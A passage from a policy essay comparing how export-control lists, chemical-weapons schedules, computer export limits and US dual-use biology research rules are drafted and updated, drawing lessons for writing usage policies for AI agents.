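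The Bureau received almost 300 comments. Its *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the objections into three kinds: the entries covered more than their drafters intended and described the target badly; they put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business; and the technology control "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". The critics included large security companies such as Symantec and FireEye, independent researchers and civil-liberties groups. The companies pointed out that their protective products hook into a system and modify its code, much as an intruder does. The Bureau had published long answers to common questions, but Bratus (2015), commenting as an academic researcher, found that they fixed neither the breadth nor the vagueness of the wording.

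The Bureau decided that the international text needed changing, so it dropped its proposed rule instead of adding exceptions to it. According to Learn Export Compliance, a website on trade controls, the government promised not to implement the 2013 controls and to seek their complete deletion. But Wassenaar changes its lists by consensus, and in December 2016 the American delegation failed to persuade the other 40 members even to narrow the language. The members agreed to narrow it a year later, but the controls stayed on the list.

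### The repair of December 2017

The first change used "command and control" in place of "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it. A laboratory monitor that exchanges data with captured malware communicates with it but, on a natural reading of the new term, doesn't command it.

The second change excluded ordinary software updates, which also alter programs from outside. To qualify, an update must run only with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator, and it must not turn the updated program into intrusion software or a controlled tool. A spyware installer disguised as an update meets neither condition.

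The third change helped researchers most. The technology controls no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. The definition of cyber incident response also requires the recipient to be responsible for dealing with the incident. The exclusion therefore depends on both the purpose and the recipient's job, and the job is easier to check. A further note preserves governments' right to verify that people who claim the exclusion qualify for it.

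None of these changes altered the definition of intrusion software, and Hinck thought it unclear how much they would help legitimate tools used for anything other than the two named activities. For example, researchers often exchange exploit techniques with peers who aren't responsible for any particular fix, and the exclusion doesn't cover these exchanges. When commenters later raised this, the Bureau declined to widen the definitions. It replied that much of what researchers share, such as descriptions of attackers' tactics, had never needed a licence.

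### The 2021 rule and its licence exception

The United States adopted the controls in October 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. The rule added a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters send the controlled items to most of the world without applying for a licence. The exception was needed partly because the Wassenaar exclusion covers only technology, so responders still needed some other permission to send software abroad, such as a copy of a botnet's command-and-control program.

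The version in force in August 2026, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, sorts recipients by country, government connection and line of business. The table shows the main results for hacking tools.

| Recipient | Can the exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country | No |
| A government body in a country on the US lists of concern, or someone acting for it | No, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
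| A bank, insurer, hospital or American subsidiary in China | Yes |
| Another private recipient in China | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| A private recipient in most other countries | Yes |

Whichever row applies, an exporter cannot use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with an information system without authorisation from its owner, operator or administrator. The Bureau has confirmed that this is the same "knowledge" standard as in the catch-all clauses, so its red-flag guidance applies here too.

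The status of a single recipient can determine whether an exporter needs a licence. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), a security specialist plans to train the defenders of a corporate partner in a country such as China. ACE covers the partner's own staff. But the partner has also invited a few government officials, who may bring technical consultants, and the specialist needs a licence to release controlled items to them. One company objected that exporters would have to check researchers' government ties before talking to them. The Bureau agreed that they sometimes would, but kept the restriction because a government could otherwise obtain the tools through a private individual.

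The Bureau received only 12 comments on the 2021 rule. It expected about 170 new licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520. That figure covers the half-hour or so needed to fill in each form, but not the time companies spend working out whether they need to apply, which probably costs more for a rule this complicated. One commenter called the estimate far too low but offered no other figure.

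Exporters could also get round the first version by adding encryption to a hacking tool. This could move the tool to a different part of the control list, where another licence exception applied. That exception had no ban on unauthorised intrusion until the Bureau added the same ban to it in May 2022.

### The spyware sales and the control's effect on them

Many critics of the 2015 proposal wanted a control on spyware. In *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce*, Anderson (2015) and five organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked for a narrower control than the one proposed. Documents leaked from Hacking Team that month had shown that its clients included some in Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan, and in Russia and Sudan, which were under sanctions. The organisations argued that lawsuits against suppliers had brought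 publicity without clearly bringing redress, and that licensing would let a government review the destination and likely use before a sale.

Their proposals anticipated much of the 2021 rule. They asked for broad authorisations to export penetration-testing products to non-governmental users, and wanted the technology control to apply only to transfers to governments or for military or police purposes. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* had also named overreach as a major danger of controlling surveillance systems, so the two camps agreed on more than the volume of protest suggests.

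There is little evidence that the control constrained the trade. The EU has had intrusion software on its control list since 2015, yet Hinck reports that revelations continued to emerge of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators, and that this helped push the EU to revise its law. The continued sales show that the control did not end the trade, but not how many sales it prevented or changed. Some may have been licensed, since a government can approve exports to a customer whose friendship it values. Anderson and the other organisations had themselves warned that the control would not cover suppliers outside the Wassenaar group.

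The excess breadth also delayed the control its supporters wanted. The American rule took effect more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision. Until then, American exporters of these tools faced only older rules, such as those on encryption and covert listening devices.

### The drafting fault, and what an agent policy can take from it

Bratus and colleagues say the mistake was "equating techniques embodied in software with just one of its potential uses". Attackers and defenders both evade protections and redirect programs, so no description of those acts could distinguish the two. The entry on internet monitoring systems, adopted at the same meeting, drew far fewer comments. It covers only equipment that performs all of several functions, including extracting data from a network that serves a whole city or country, searching it for personal information and mapping people's relationships.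 Few defensive products do all of that. The entry may also have drawn fewer comments because fewer companies sell such equipment.

Bratus and colleagues proposed replacing intrusion with exfiltration, meaning sending data out of a system without informed permission from its creator, a user or an administrator. This is much closer to what spyware is for, and it would not cover a penetration tester working with the client's permission. But it would miss software that wipes a dissident's laptop or plants false evidence on it. The negotiators kept the broad description and exempted specific activities. The United States then added exclusions for untrusted users and for unauthorised intrusion.

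The cyber clauses of an agent policy face the same overlap. A ban on "writing exploit code" would stop a researcher from proving a flaw to a manufacturer, whereas a ban on entering or disrupting a system without its owner's authorisation would still allow this if the researcher tests a system they own or have permission to attack. The policy should also explicitly permit vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Its exclusions should cover working tools as well as explanations, since a gap between the two left the botnet responders dependent on a separate exception. The encryption loophole suggests that policy writers should also check whether a user can escape the ban by presenting the same task under another heading of the policy.

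The restrictions on users transfer less well to AI agents. Spyware companies sell mainly to governments, so an exporter can judge much of the risk from a buyer's country and government ties. But the person who misuses an agent may be a private criminal in a friendly country, and the ACE exception would allow that export unless the exporter had reason for suspicion. A provider would learn more from evidence that the user is a security professional with permission to test the target, and verified-access programmes can collect some of this evidence.

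Export law also leaves out much of what an agent does. The Bureau confirms in its answers that the regulations cover exports of goods, software and technology but not services, so running a penetration test on a foreign client from an American server needs no licence. The control also excludes exploits and published hacking tools. These omissions make sense for a rule about what crosses a border, because researchers need to share exploits and tools, and other laws punish break-ins. But an agent can write an exploit, or download a published tool, and use it against a hospital in the same session. Its provider therefore has to judge the intrusion itself, and the only test the 2013 entry and its revisions offer for this is whether the system's owner authorised it.

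## Keeping control lists up to date: nerve agents, computers and the Wassenaar list

The Wassenaar states took four years to repair the intrusion-software entry, which was too broad from the start. An entry that was right when adopted can also become outdated, because somebody develops a new weapon or a rare machine becomes common. This has happened to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the American limits on computer exports and the Wassenaar list. How much it mattered depended largely on which other rules applied in the meantime.

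### A ban by purpose, with lists beneath it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states, has been in force since 1997. It lists chemicals, but its ban doesn't depend on the lists. The treaty treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless someone makes, keeps or uses it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. This test is called the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

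Chlorine is on none of the lists, and water companies buy it by the tonne, but it becomes a chemical weapon when an army releases it to kill people. According to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, the drafters banned purposes rather than substances so that the treaty would also cover chemicals developed in the future.

The quantity requirement gives inspectors some evidence of purpose beyond what a government tells them. In *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, calls this requirement the "principle of consistency". A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent, but it has no use for a tonne. An AI provider could apply the same test to a profiling agent, since a user who claims to be vetting one job candidate does not need the home addresses of 5,000 strangers.

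A ban defined by purpose still needs updating, because people disagree about what the permitted purposes include. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention deliberately left "law enforcement" ambiguous to reach agreement, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). Governments then argued for years over whether police could use aerosols that act on the central nervous system. In December 2021 the member states voted that such use did not count as law enforcement.

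Besides the ban, three schedules of chemicals help determine what governments must declare and which sites inspectors visit. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with considerable peaceful uses, and those in Schedule 3 are common in industry. A chemical missing from all three is still illegal as a weapon, but a laboratory that makes a small amount of it does not have to declare it.

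### How the Novichok agents joined the schedules

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Both survived. In June, Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury, sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent, and died in July. Britain accused Russia, which denies involvement.

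No schedule listed the agent, although Western governments knew about the Novichok programme by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that those governments kept it out of the treaty negotiations because naming the agents might have exposed intelligence sources and revealed a new class of nerve agent to other weapons programmes. AI providers face a similar problem when they decide how precisely to describe a dangerous request in a public policy.

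The attack was still illegal under the general purpose criterion, but because of the omission, governments did not have to declare Novichok work the way they had to declare work on Schedule 1 chemicals.

Changes to the schedules follow a quicker procedure than amendments to the treaty. An amendment fails if a single member votes against it, and takes effect only after ratification. Any member may propose a change to the schedules, and the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two families of Novichok agents. The table compares the time limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* with the progress of that proposal, which the members adopted in the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

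| Step | Time limit | Joint proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal reaches the OPCW's Director-General | None | 16 October 2018 |
| The Director-General evaluates it | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 |
| The Executive Council, a smaller governing body, makes a recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019 |
| Members may object | 90 days from the recommendation | Russia objected in April 2019 |
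| The conference of all members decides | Its next session | 27 November 2019 |
| The Director-General notifies the members | None | 10 December 2019 |
| The change takes effect | Normally 180 days from notification | 7 June 2020 |

Russia's objection stopped the recommendation from taking effect automatically and sent the decision to the conference. The conference tries to reach consensus but can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority, so Russia could not block the change alone. Without the objection, the change would probably have taken effect around October 2019, about eight months sooner.

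Russia had submitted a rival proposal with five parts. The Council didn't recommend it, because members disagreed about whether the chemicals in the fifth part met the written criteria for Schedule 1. Russia suggested merging the two proposals, but the sponsors of the joint proposal refused. In September 2019 Russia dropped the fifth part, and two months later the conference adopted both proposals together. According to CBW Events, the formal proceedings took a few seconds.

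The new entries brought duties that the ban alone had not imposed. Under the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a government planning a new facility for the listed chemicals must declare it at least 180 days before work begins. It must also report past and planned work every year, accept inspections and give notice of transfers to other members. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt from the declarations and inspections.

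### Listing a family or a single chemical

A family entry describes a structure that a group of chemicals share and how they may differ. It covers every chemical that fits the description, including ones nobody has made, while a single-chemical entry covers only the chemical it names. The joint proposal listed two large Novichok families, and the matching parts of Russia's proposal would have covered only some members of each. Russia's proposal also added one more Novichok agent individually and two families of an unrelated type of nerve agent that the United States had researched but never turned into weapons.

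Costanzi and Koblentz object to the single listing because a weapons programme could develop a close relative of the named chemical that Schedule 1 doesn't cover. They recommend listing the named chemical's whole family, as the joint proposal did for the others. The general purpose criterion would still ban the relative as a weapon, which limits the damage from such a gap.

An entry that lists a whole family of chemicals may cover harmless ones that nobody has studied yet. In August 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked American companies whether the proposed additions would affect legitimate chemical, biotechnology or pharmaceutical work. The risk was probably small for the Novichok agents, because the OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful uses for them.

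A drafter of an agent policy chooses between the same two forms. A ban on a named face-search website would not cover a competitor that opened later. A ban on "any service that identifies a person from a photograph" would cover the competitor, but also a museum's tool for identifying the sitters in old portraits. The broad form suits activities with almost no innocent uses, but facial recognition has many.

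### Speed limits for computers

American limits on computer exports went out of date in the opposite way, by still covering machines that had become ordinary. The regulations rated computers by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like the volume limit for reactors, this measure didn't depend on the buyer. But a 100-litre reactor does the same job now as it did in 1990, whereas a shop may sell computers as fast as a national laboratory's was ten years earlier.

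In the early 1990s the government classed computers of 195 MTOPS or more as supercomputers, and by 1994 it had raised that threshold to 1,500. In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers with different limits. The table gives the speeds above which exporters needed a licence to sell computers to Tier 3 countries, which included China, India, Pakistan and Russia.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
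|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in a little over six years, or doubled about every 16 months on average. Four of the five increases came within about 18 months, after a long period in which the limits stayed the same while computers got faster.

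Congress had made some of the limits harder to change. In 1997, after reports that American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, it required exporters to notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The president had to wait 180 days before a higher threshold could take effect. The Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that Apple launched in August 1999, exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS threshold. Apple used this in an advertisement that showed tanks surrounding the computer, which the government supposedly classed as a weapon. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

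The older machines were still dangerous after the increases. A 7,000-MTOPS computer was as useful to a bomb designer in 2002 as in 1995, but by 2002 so many companies sold computers that fast that a licence requirement could no longer keep them from a determined buyer. A speed threshold is useful only while the machines above it are rare enough to track and necessary for something dangerous.

Buyers could also link many uncontrolled computers to reach a controlled level of performance. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, called the controls ineffective because they applied only to individual computers. The order for four 80-litre reactors exploited the same weakness.

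Manufacturers can also design products to stay within a published limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data transfer between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of an existing chip with its transfer speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later, a revised rule dropped transfer speed as a criterion.

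Changing the unit of measurement didn't solve the problem either. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, which better reflected how newer computers worked, and set the limit at 0.75. By 2023 it had raised the limit to 70.

A usage policy that barred agents from working unattended for more than an hour would have much the same faults. Agents could do more in an hour each year as they got faster, and a user could split a long job into runs of 59 minutes. If a provider needs a number like this, it should record the reason for choosing it and set a date to check whether the reason still holds.

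### The Wassenaar list since 2022

Any of the 42 Wassenaar states can propose a change to the list, but they decide by consensus, so one state can block a change (NTI, *Wassenaar Arrangement*). A report quoted in WorldECR (2024) criticises the need for unanimity and the single plenary meeting a year. It also notes that Russia, which is a member, would not vote for its own removal.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies restricted trade with Russia. SIPRI notes that they based their lists of restricted goods partly on the international control lists. A new Wassenaar entry could therefore lead to a new sanction, which gave Russia a reason to object. Russia blocked several proposed additions, though the members still agreed on smaller updates. SIPRI reports that the vetoes led a growing number of states, and the EU, to adopt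 controls without waiting for consensus.

The Wassenaar Arrangement isn't legally binding, and its members may control more than the common list requires. In 2023 Spain restricted quantum computers, starting with low-error machines of 34 qubits, the basic units of quantum computing. The Netherlands restricted equipment for making advanced chips. Britain and Canada adopted controls on similar technologies in 2024. That September the United States added its own controls and let exporters send many of the newly controlled items without a licence to countries with equivalent controls.

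The national route was quicker but sometimes gave companies less explanation. The quantum thresholds surprised people in the field, and the British government would not explain them beyond citing national security. A company that doesn't know the reason for a threshold can't easily predict when it will change or argue that it is set at the wrong level.

EU member states also faced the problem that separate national lists could give companies in a single market different duties. The EU's dual-use regulation partly addresses this. Governments notify the European Commission of their national lists, and the Commission publishes a compilation. Other member states can then require authorisation for the items on it, but they don't have to, so differences may remain. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes the July 2026 edition.

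In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission looked for a way to add items to the common EU list that some members of an international group supported but others had blocked. According to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*, the Commission proposed using a delegated act, which lets it amend the list without passing a new regulation. Parliament and the Council of member states' governments have two months to object.

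The Commission took this route in 2025. According to the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the update combined changes agreed internationally in 2024 with controls that had not won unanimous support there but that EU member states backed. The Commission adopted it on 8 September and published it on 14 November, and it took effect the next day. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* calls this the first such update to include items from outside the international groups. These items are numbered in a separate "500" series so that exporters can recognise them.

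Britain has had its own list since leaving the EU, and also amended it in 2025. The UK government's *UK export control list* (2025) uses code letters to show which international agreement an entry comes from, such as W for Wassenaar. The letters help companies that sell from several countries, because entries from an international agreement are more likely to apply elsewhere.

By 2026 the EU's new route had become part of the yearly update. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that September's revision again combined international decisions with further commitments by member states. The additions included chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips. *Check your material master* (2026), by the trade-software company AEB, places much of the new chipmaking equipment in the 500 series and gives 20 November as the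 date the update took effect. Further British amendments were due to take effect on 1 December, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

Wassenaar members continued to update less contentious entries, including those on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment at the December 2025 plenary. The EU took almost a year to put the plenary's decisions into law. The next plenary was due in December 2026, with Russia still a member and the consensus rule unchanged.

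### Who can change each list, and how fast

| | Chemical weapons schedules | US computer limits | Wassenaar list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change | Any member state | The US administration | Any participating state |
| What can stop it | More than a third of the votes at the conference | An act of Congress | One objection |
| How long it takes | Almost 20 months for the Novichok families | Two to six months' wait for the notification limit, after years without an increase | Almost a year from agreement to EU law; no limit if a state objects |
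| How coverage ends | The same procedure as for additions | A higher limit releases slower machines | Consensus |
| What applies in the meantime | The general purpose criterion | Catch-all clauses | National lists and catch-all clauses |

Slow updates were least risky for the chemical schedules, because a ban based on purpose already covered unlisted weapons. Export catch-alls provide only part of that protection for the other two lists, and they don't help a company whose harmless product stays on a list after the reason for controlling it has gone. The company has to keep applying for licences until somebody changes the entry.

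### Removing entries and setting review dates

Under a consensus rule, one state can block the removal of an entry as well as the addition of one, as the United States found when it wanted the intrusion-software controls deleted. The Wassenaar states do remove entries when no state objects. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), they deleted controls on certain temperature sensors and on underwater vision and lighting systems because these no longer had military significance. There is much less precedent for removing entries from the chemical schedules, where the 2019 decisions were the first changes of any kind since the treaty began.

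If an entry has an expiry date, anyone who wants to keep it has to act before it lapses. In the holding category of the American control list, the Bureau can control a new item for a year, and must then move it to a permanent entry, extend the control or let it lapse. Other rules require a review without making anything expire, such as the four-year review in US policy on dangerous biology research. AI companies tend to revise their usage policies about once a year, but they may not reconsider each old prohibition when they do.

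The EU regulation gave the Commission the power to amend the list for five years from 9 September 2021, with a report due at least nine months before the end of that period. The entries themselves have no expiry date. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) is dated 24 July 2026, more than seven months after the deadline. In about two pages, it counts seven uses of the power, six of them to update the list, and recommends extending the power for another five years. It doesn't assess whether any entry still serves a purpose. A review date for an agent policy should therefore come with questions to answer about each clause, such as how many legitimate users it stopped and whether the technique it names still matters.

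### The case for slow revision

Companies and researchers need time to adapt to new entries. AEB points out that every addition to the EU list creates a licensing requirement, and exporters have to check their product records against each update. A manufacturer may spend several years developing a machine, and a sudden change to the list could stop it from selling to its main customers. The OPCW let laboratories already working with the newly scheduled chemicals at declared sites continue while their governments updated the paperwork, instead of stopping for the usual 180-day notice period.

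Slow procedures also make it harder to change a list for a bad reason. The Council could judge the fifth part of Russia's proposal against written criteria, and its members had time to examine the chemicals. A consensus rule stops a powerful state from using the common list against a competitor's industry, though it also lets Russia block entries that most members want. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models took effect at once and had none of these protections.

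Advance notice can also help states avoid new rules. Facilities dismantled before the Novichok entries took effect in June 2020 did not have to be declared. Costanzi and Koblentz point to Shikhany, the Russian site where former Soviet scientists say they developed the agents. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the site. Doing so before the entries took effect would remove any duty to declare it.

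An AI provider can narrow a prohibition immediately, because nobody has to change their work to comply. It should normally give notice and a reason before widening one, because the change can stop a product that a customer has spent months building on the provider's agent. If a dangerous use appears before the notice period ends, a ban defined by purpose lets the provider act against it without rushing a change to the list.

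## US oversight of dual-use biology research, from a list of agents to a list of outcomes

The American rules on dual-use biology research cover experiments, whereas export lists and chemical schedules cover goods and substances, so the people applying the American rules have to predict what an experiment will produce. Starting in 2004, advisers and officials defined dangerous experiments by their outcomes. They later defined them by outcome and pathogen together, and since July 2026 they have again defined them mainly by outcome.

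The US rules on dual use research of concern (DURC) cover legitimate life-science research whose results someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm. The rules are conditions on federal funding, so a university that ignores them can lose its grants. They mostly don't cover companies that take no government money, although separate laws control who may hold the most dangerous pathogens.

### The experiments of concern

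In 2004 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Its committee, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that experts should review in advance. These experiments would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resist useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, let it infect new hosts, help it evade detection, or turn it into a weapon.

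The committee listed outcomes but no pathogens. It wanted universities to handle the reviews through the committees that already checked their genetic engineering work, so a researcher with a doubtful case would only have to discuss it with colleagues. A list used to decide funding needs clearer boundaries, which the government added eight years later.

### One agent, one effect and one judgement

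In 2011, two research teams reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes how the government asked its biosecurity advisory board whether journals should publish the papers. The board first recommended leaving out some details, then reversed itself, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. The government had no general policy on such work until it issued one in March 2012.

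Under the 2012 policy, a project counted as DURC only if it met three tests:

- **Agent:** it used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, including those that cause anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox.
- **Effect:** its funders or researchers could reasonably anticipate one of seven listed effects, most of them close to the 2004 experiments of concern.
- **Judgement:** someone could directly misapply the results to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

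If a project met all three, the funding agency weighed its risks and benefits and reviewed a plan for reducing the risks. The agency could refuse to fund the project if no plan was good enough.

Researchers can apply the agent test in seconds because they know which organism they work on. The effect test requires a scientist's time, and the judgement may require a committee. Suppose a funder receives 10,000 life-science proposals a year, 300 of them involve listed agents, and each full judgement takes two hours. Judging every proposal would take 20,000 hours. Judging only those on listed agents would take 600, and the effect test would reduce that further. The agent and effect tests therefore filter proposals with little effort before anyone applies a standard, and they save the most work when the standard takes a long time to apply.

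Medical Xpress (2014) reported that by September 2014 officials had checked a few hundred projects involving the 15 agents and found that only a handful met the criteria for special attention. That month the government issued a companion policy for universities and other institutions. It required scientists to tell their employers about projects that raised concerns, and employers to evaluate those projects and report to the government. A White House official explained that scientists know their own research best, and that new concerns can arise after the government's review.

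A filter like this fails unnoticed, because a project that doesn't involve a listed agent is never assessed. The 15 agents included no coronaviruses. The policy would have caught the H5N1 experiments, as Epstein points out, but H5N1 was already well known when the policy was written.

### Horsepox

In January 2018, scientists at the University of Alberta in Canada published a paper on recreating horsepox, a relative of smallpox that they believed no longer existed in nature. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company that hoped to develop a smallpox vaccine from the virus, paid for the work. Critics worried mainly that the paper might help someone recreate smallpox.

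The American policies didn't cover this research, for two separate reasons. First, horsepox wasn't one of the 15 listed agents. Recreating an extinct agent was one of the seven effects, but it counted only if the agent was on the list, which included smallpox but not its relatives. Second, the policies applied to a foreign laboratory only when the US government funded its work, and a company had funded this research. Neither adding horsepox to the list nor a federal grant would have been enough on its own to bring the research under the policies.

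The judgement test suited the case well because it covered the misuse of knowledge, which was the worry. But no American reviewer had to apply it. If an AI provider told its agent to look closely only at questions about a fixed list of pathogens, it would leave the same gap that a single-chemical entry leaves in the chemical schedules.

### Separate rules for pandemic pathogens

The 2012 policy held research that might start a pandemic to the same standard as research with much smaller risks. In 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote a stricter framework for H5N1 alone, with seven conditions for projects to meet. Epstein considers the most important condition to be that natural evolution could produce the virus, which he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a laboratory builds a pathogen that would never have evolved naturally, the pathogen could escape, and the research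 helps protect people only against a disease the laboratory created.

In August 2013, HHS extended the framework to cover H7N9, a different bird flu that Chinese authorities had linked to deaths earlier that year. In 2014, after several accidents with dangerous pathogens at government laboratories, the White House stopped funding certain work on influenza, MERS and SARS viruses while it developed a general policy.

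In 2016, the advisory board recommended reviewing any project likely to produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen, whatever organism the researchers started with. Epstein calls this the first definition in the field based on risk instead of a list. The government adopted the definition in 2017 for what it called enhanced potential pandemic pathogens.

Small changes in wording altered the policy's effect. The board had listed disease surveillance and vaccine development as examples of work that would generally not need review. The 2017 policy turned these examples into exemptions, so a vaccine project could go unreviewed even if it made a virus much more dangerous. The 2024 policy changed them back into examples of work "not typically within scope". HHS also weakened the conditions when it applied the 2017 policy to its own grants. The White House text required projects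 to "satisfy" the conditions, but HHS asked reviewers to "consider" them, so a strong score on one could make up for failure on another. Epstein notes that nobody outside knows whether this change affected any decision.

Drafters of a usage policy face the same two questions. An exemption for "security research" permits anything done under that name, whereas a note that security research usually causes no concern lets the provider act when it does. If a provider wants a condition to be mandatory, such as the system owner's permission for an intrusion test, it should not put that condition in a list of factors to consider.

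### How reviewers applied the definitions

In the title of a 2014 article, the sociologist Brian Rappert asked why there had not been more research of concern. One possible answer is that dangerous experiments are rare. Another is that reviewers compare each project separately with published work, so each seems to add little, even if a series of them adds a lot. The first person to assess a project is also usually the scientist who wants to do it, who has an incentive not to flag it.

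The count for pandemic pathogens was lower still. Epstein found that HHS reviewed only four proposals in about seven years under its 2017 framework. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. People who had helped write the policy were surprised that HHS had reviewed so few.

A survey by Gillum and colleagues suggests that institutions saw far more of this work. They asked biosafety professionals at a wide range of American research institutions whether theirs did research that "may generate" enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Of the 361 people who answered, 63 (about 17%) said yes. Some may work at the same institution, so the number of institutions is uncertain, but Epstein thinks it was probably many tens. He concludes that either the respondents thought the category was much broader than it is, or the policy was missing most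 of the research it was meant for.

The two figures probably overstate the gap. The survey question covered research at the institution regardless of who funded it, while HHS reviewed only proposals it might fund. The survey's "may generate" is also a lower threshold than the policy's "reasonably anticipated". But the rule depends on institutions to recognise the research it covers, so it has a serious fault if biosafety professionals misread the category.

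Even senior officials and politicians used the term "gain-of-function" differently. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had paid for gain-of-function research on coronaviruses in Wuhan. Anthony Fauci, who ran one of its institutes, denied it. Paul meant research that made a virus more harmful in some way, while Fauci meant research that required review under the 2017 policy. Epstein thinks the policy's wording left enough room for judgement that NIH could conclude the Wuhan research did not require review, although others might disagree.

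NIH had put a much clearer term in the Wuhan grant. If any modified virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original in culture, the researchers had to stop the work and report it. Growth is only a rough guide to danger, but the laboratory could check it without interpreting a policy. A provider could similarly apply the chemical treaty's quantity test to profiling by pausing the task at a set number of home addresses so that a person can judge it.

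### The 2024 policy and its named exclusions

*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined the earlier policies and sorted research into two categories. Category 1 kept the three-part DURC test but replaced the 15 agents with a much longer list. The new list included all the pathogens and toxins on the government's existing register of dangerous agents, every human pathogen in the highest of NIH's four risk groups, and most of those in the second-highest. If a new pathogen had no risk group, the institution had to determine what laboratory safety level it needed, and the policy covered it if that level was one of the two highest.

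The drafters then removed some pathogens by name, including HIV, the tuberculosis bacterium, several disease-causing fungi, and the milder form of the mpox virus (unless it carried the more severe form's virulence genes). These organisms rank high in a system written for laboratory safety because they are dangerous to handle, but handling risk is a poor guide to how much damage someone could do with the results of research. Borrowing an existing list saved the drafters work, and the exclusions corrected some of the places where it didn't suit their purpose.

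The seven effects became nine, largely because the drafters split combined entries. Recreating an extinct pathogen moved to Category 2, which covered pathogens with pandemic potential and required more senior review. An official at roughly the level of an assistant secretary had to make the final funding decision. The government named smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus as extinct or eradicated pathogens in this category. Recreating horsepox would probably still have escaped review, even with federal funding.

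The U.S. government also used the policy to try to settle an old argument about whether anyone can "reasonably anticipate" what an experiment will produce. Some researchers had objected that nobody can, since otherwise there would be no need to do the experiment. Epstein replies that a review before the experiment has to rely on predictions, because waiting for the result would defeat its purpose. The policy defines the phrase as covering outcomes that relevant experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes those that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The definition sets no numerical threshold, but it does identify whose opinion counts.

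COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that need review and puts substantial new burdens on researchers and review committees. But the policy was narrower than a proposal from the year before, which many scientists had criticised, according to the *Science* article in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

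Epstein thought it an improvement in most respects but was surprised that it no longer included the No Blue Sky principle. Researchers still had to show that the benefits justified the risks, but without the principle they could argue that fundamental knowledge might one day help against a future pandemic. A benefit that vague can justify almost any risk. An exception for "research" in a usage policy has the same weakness unless the user has to name a specific benefit.

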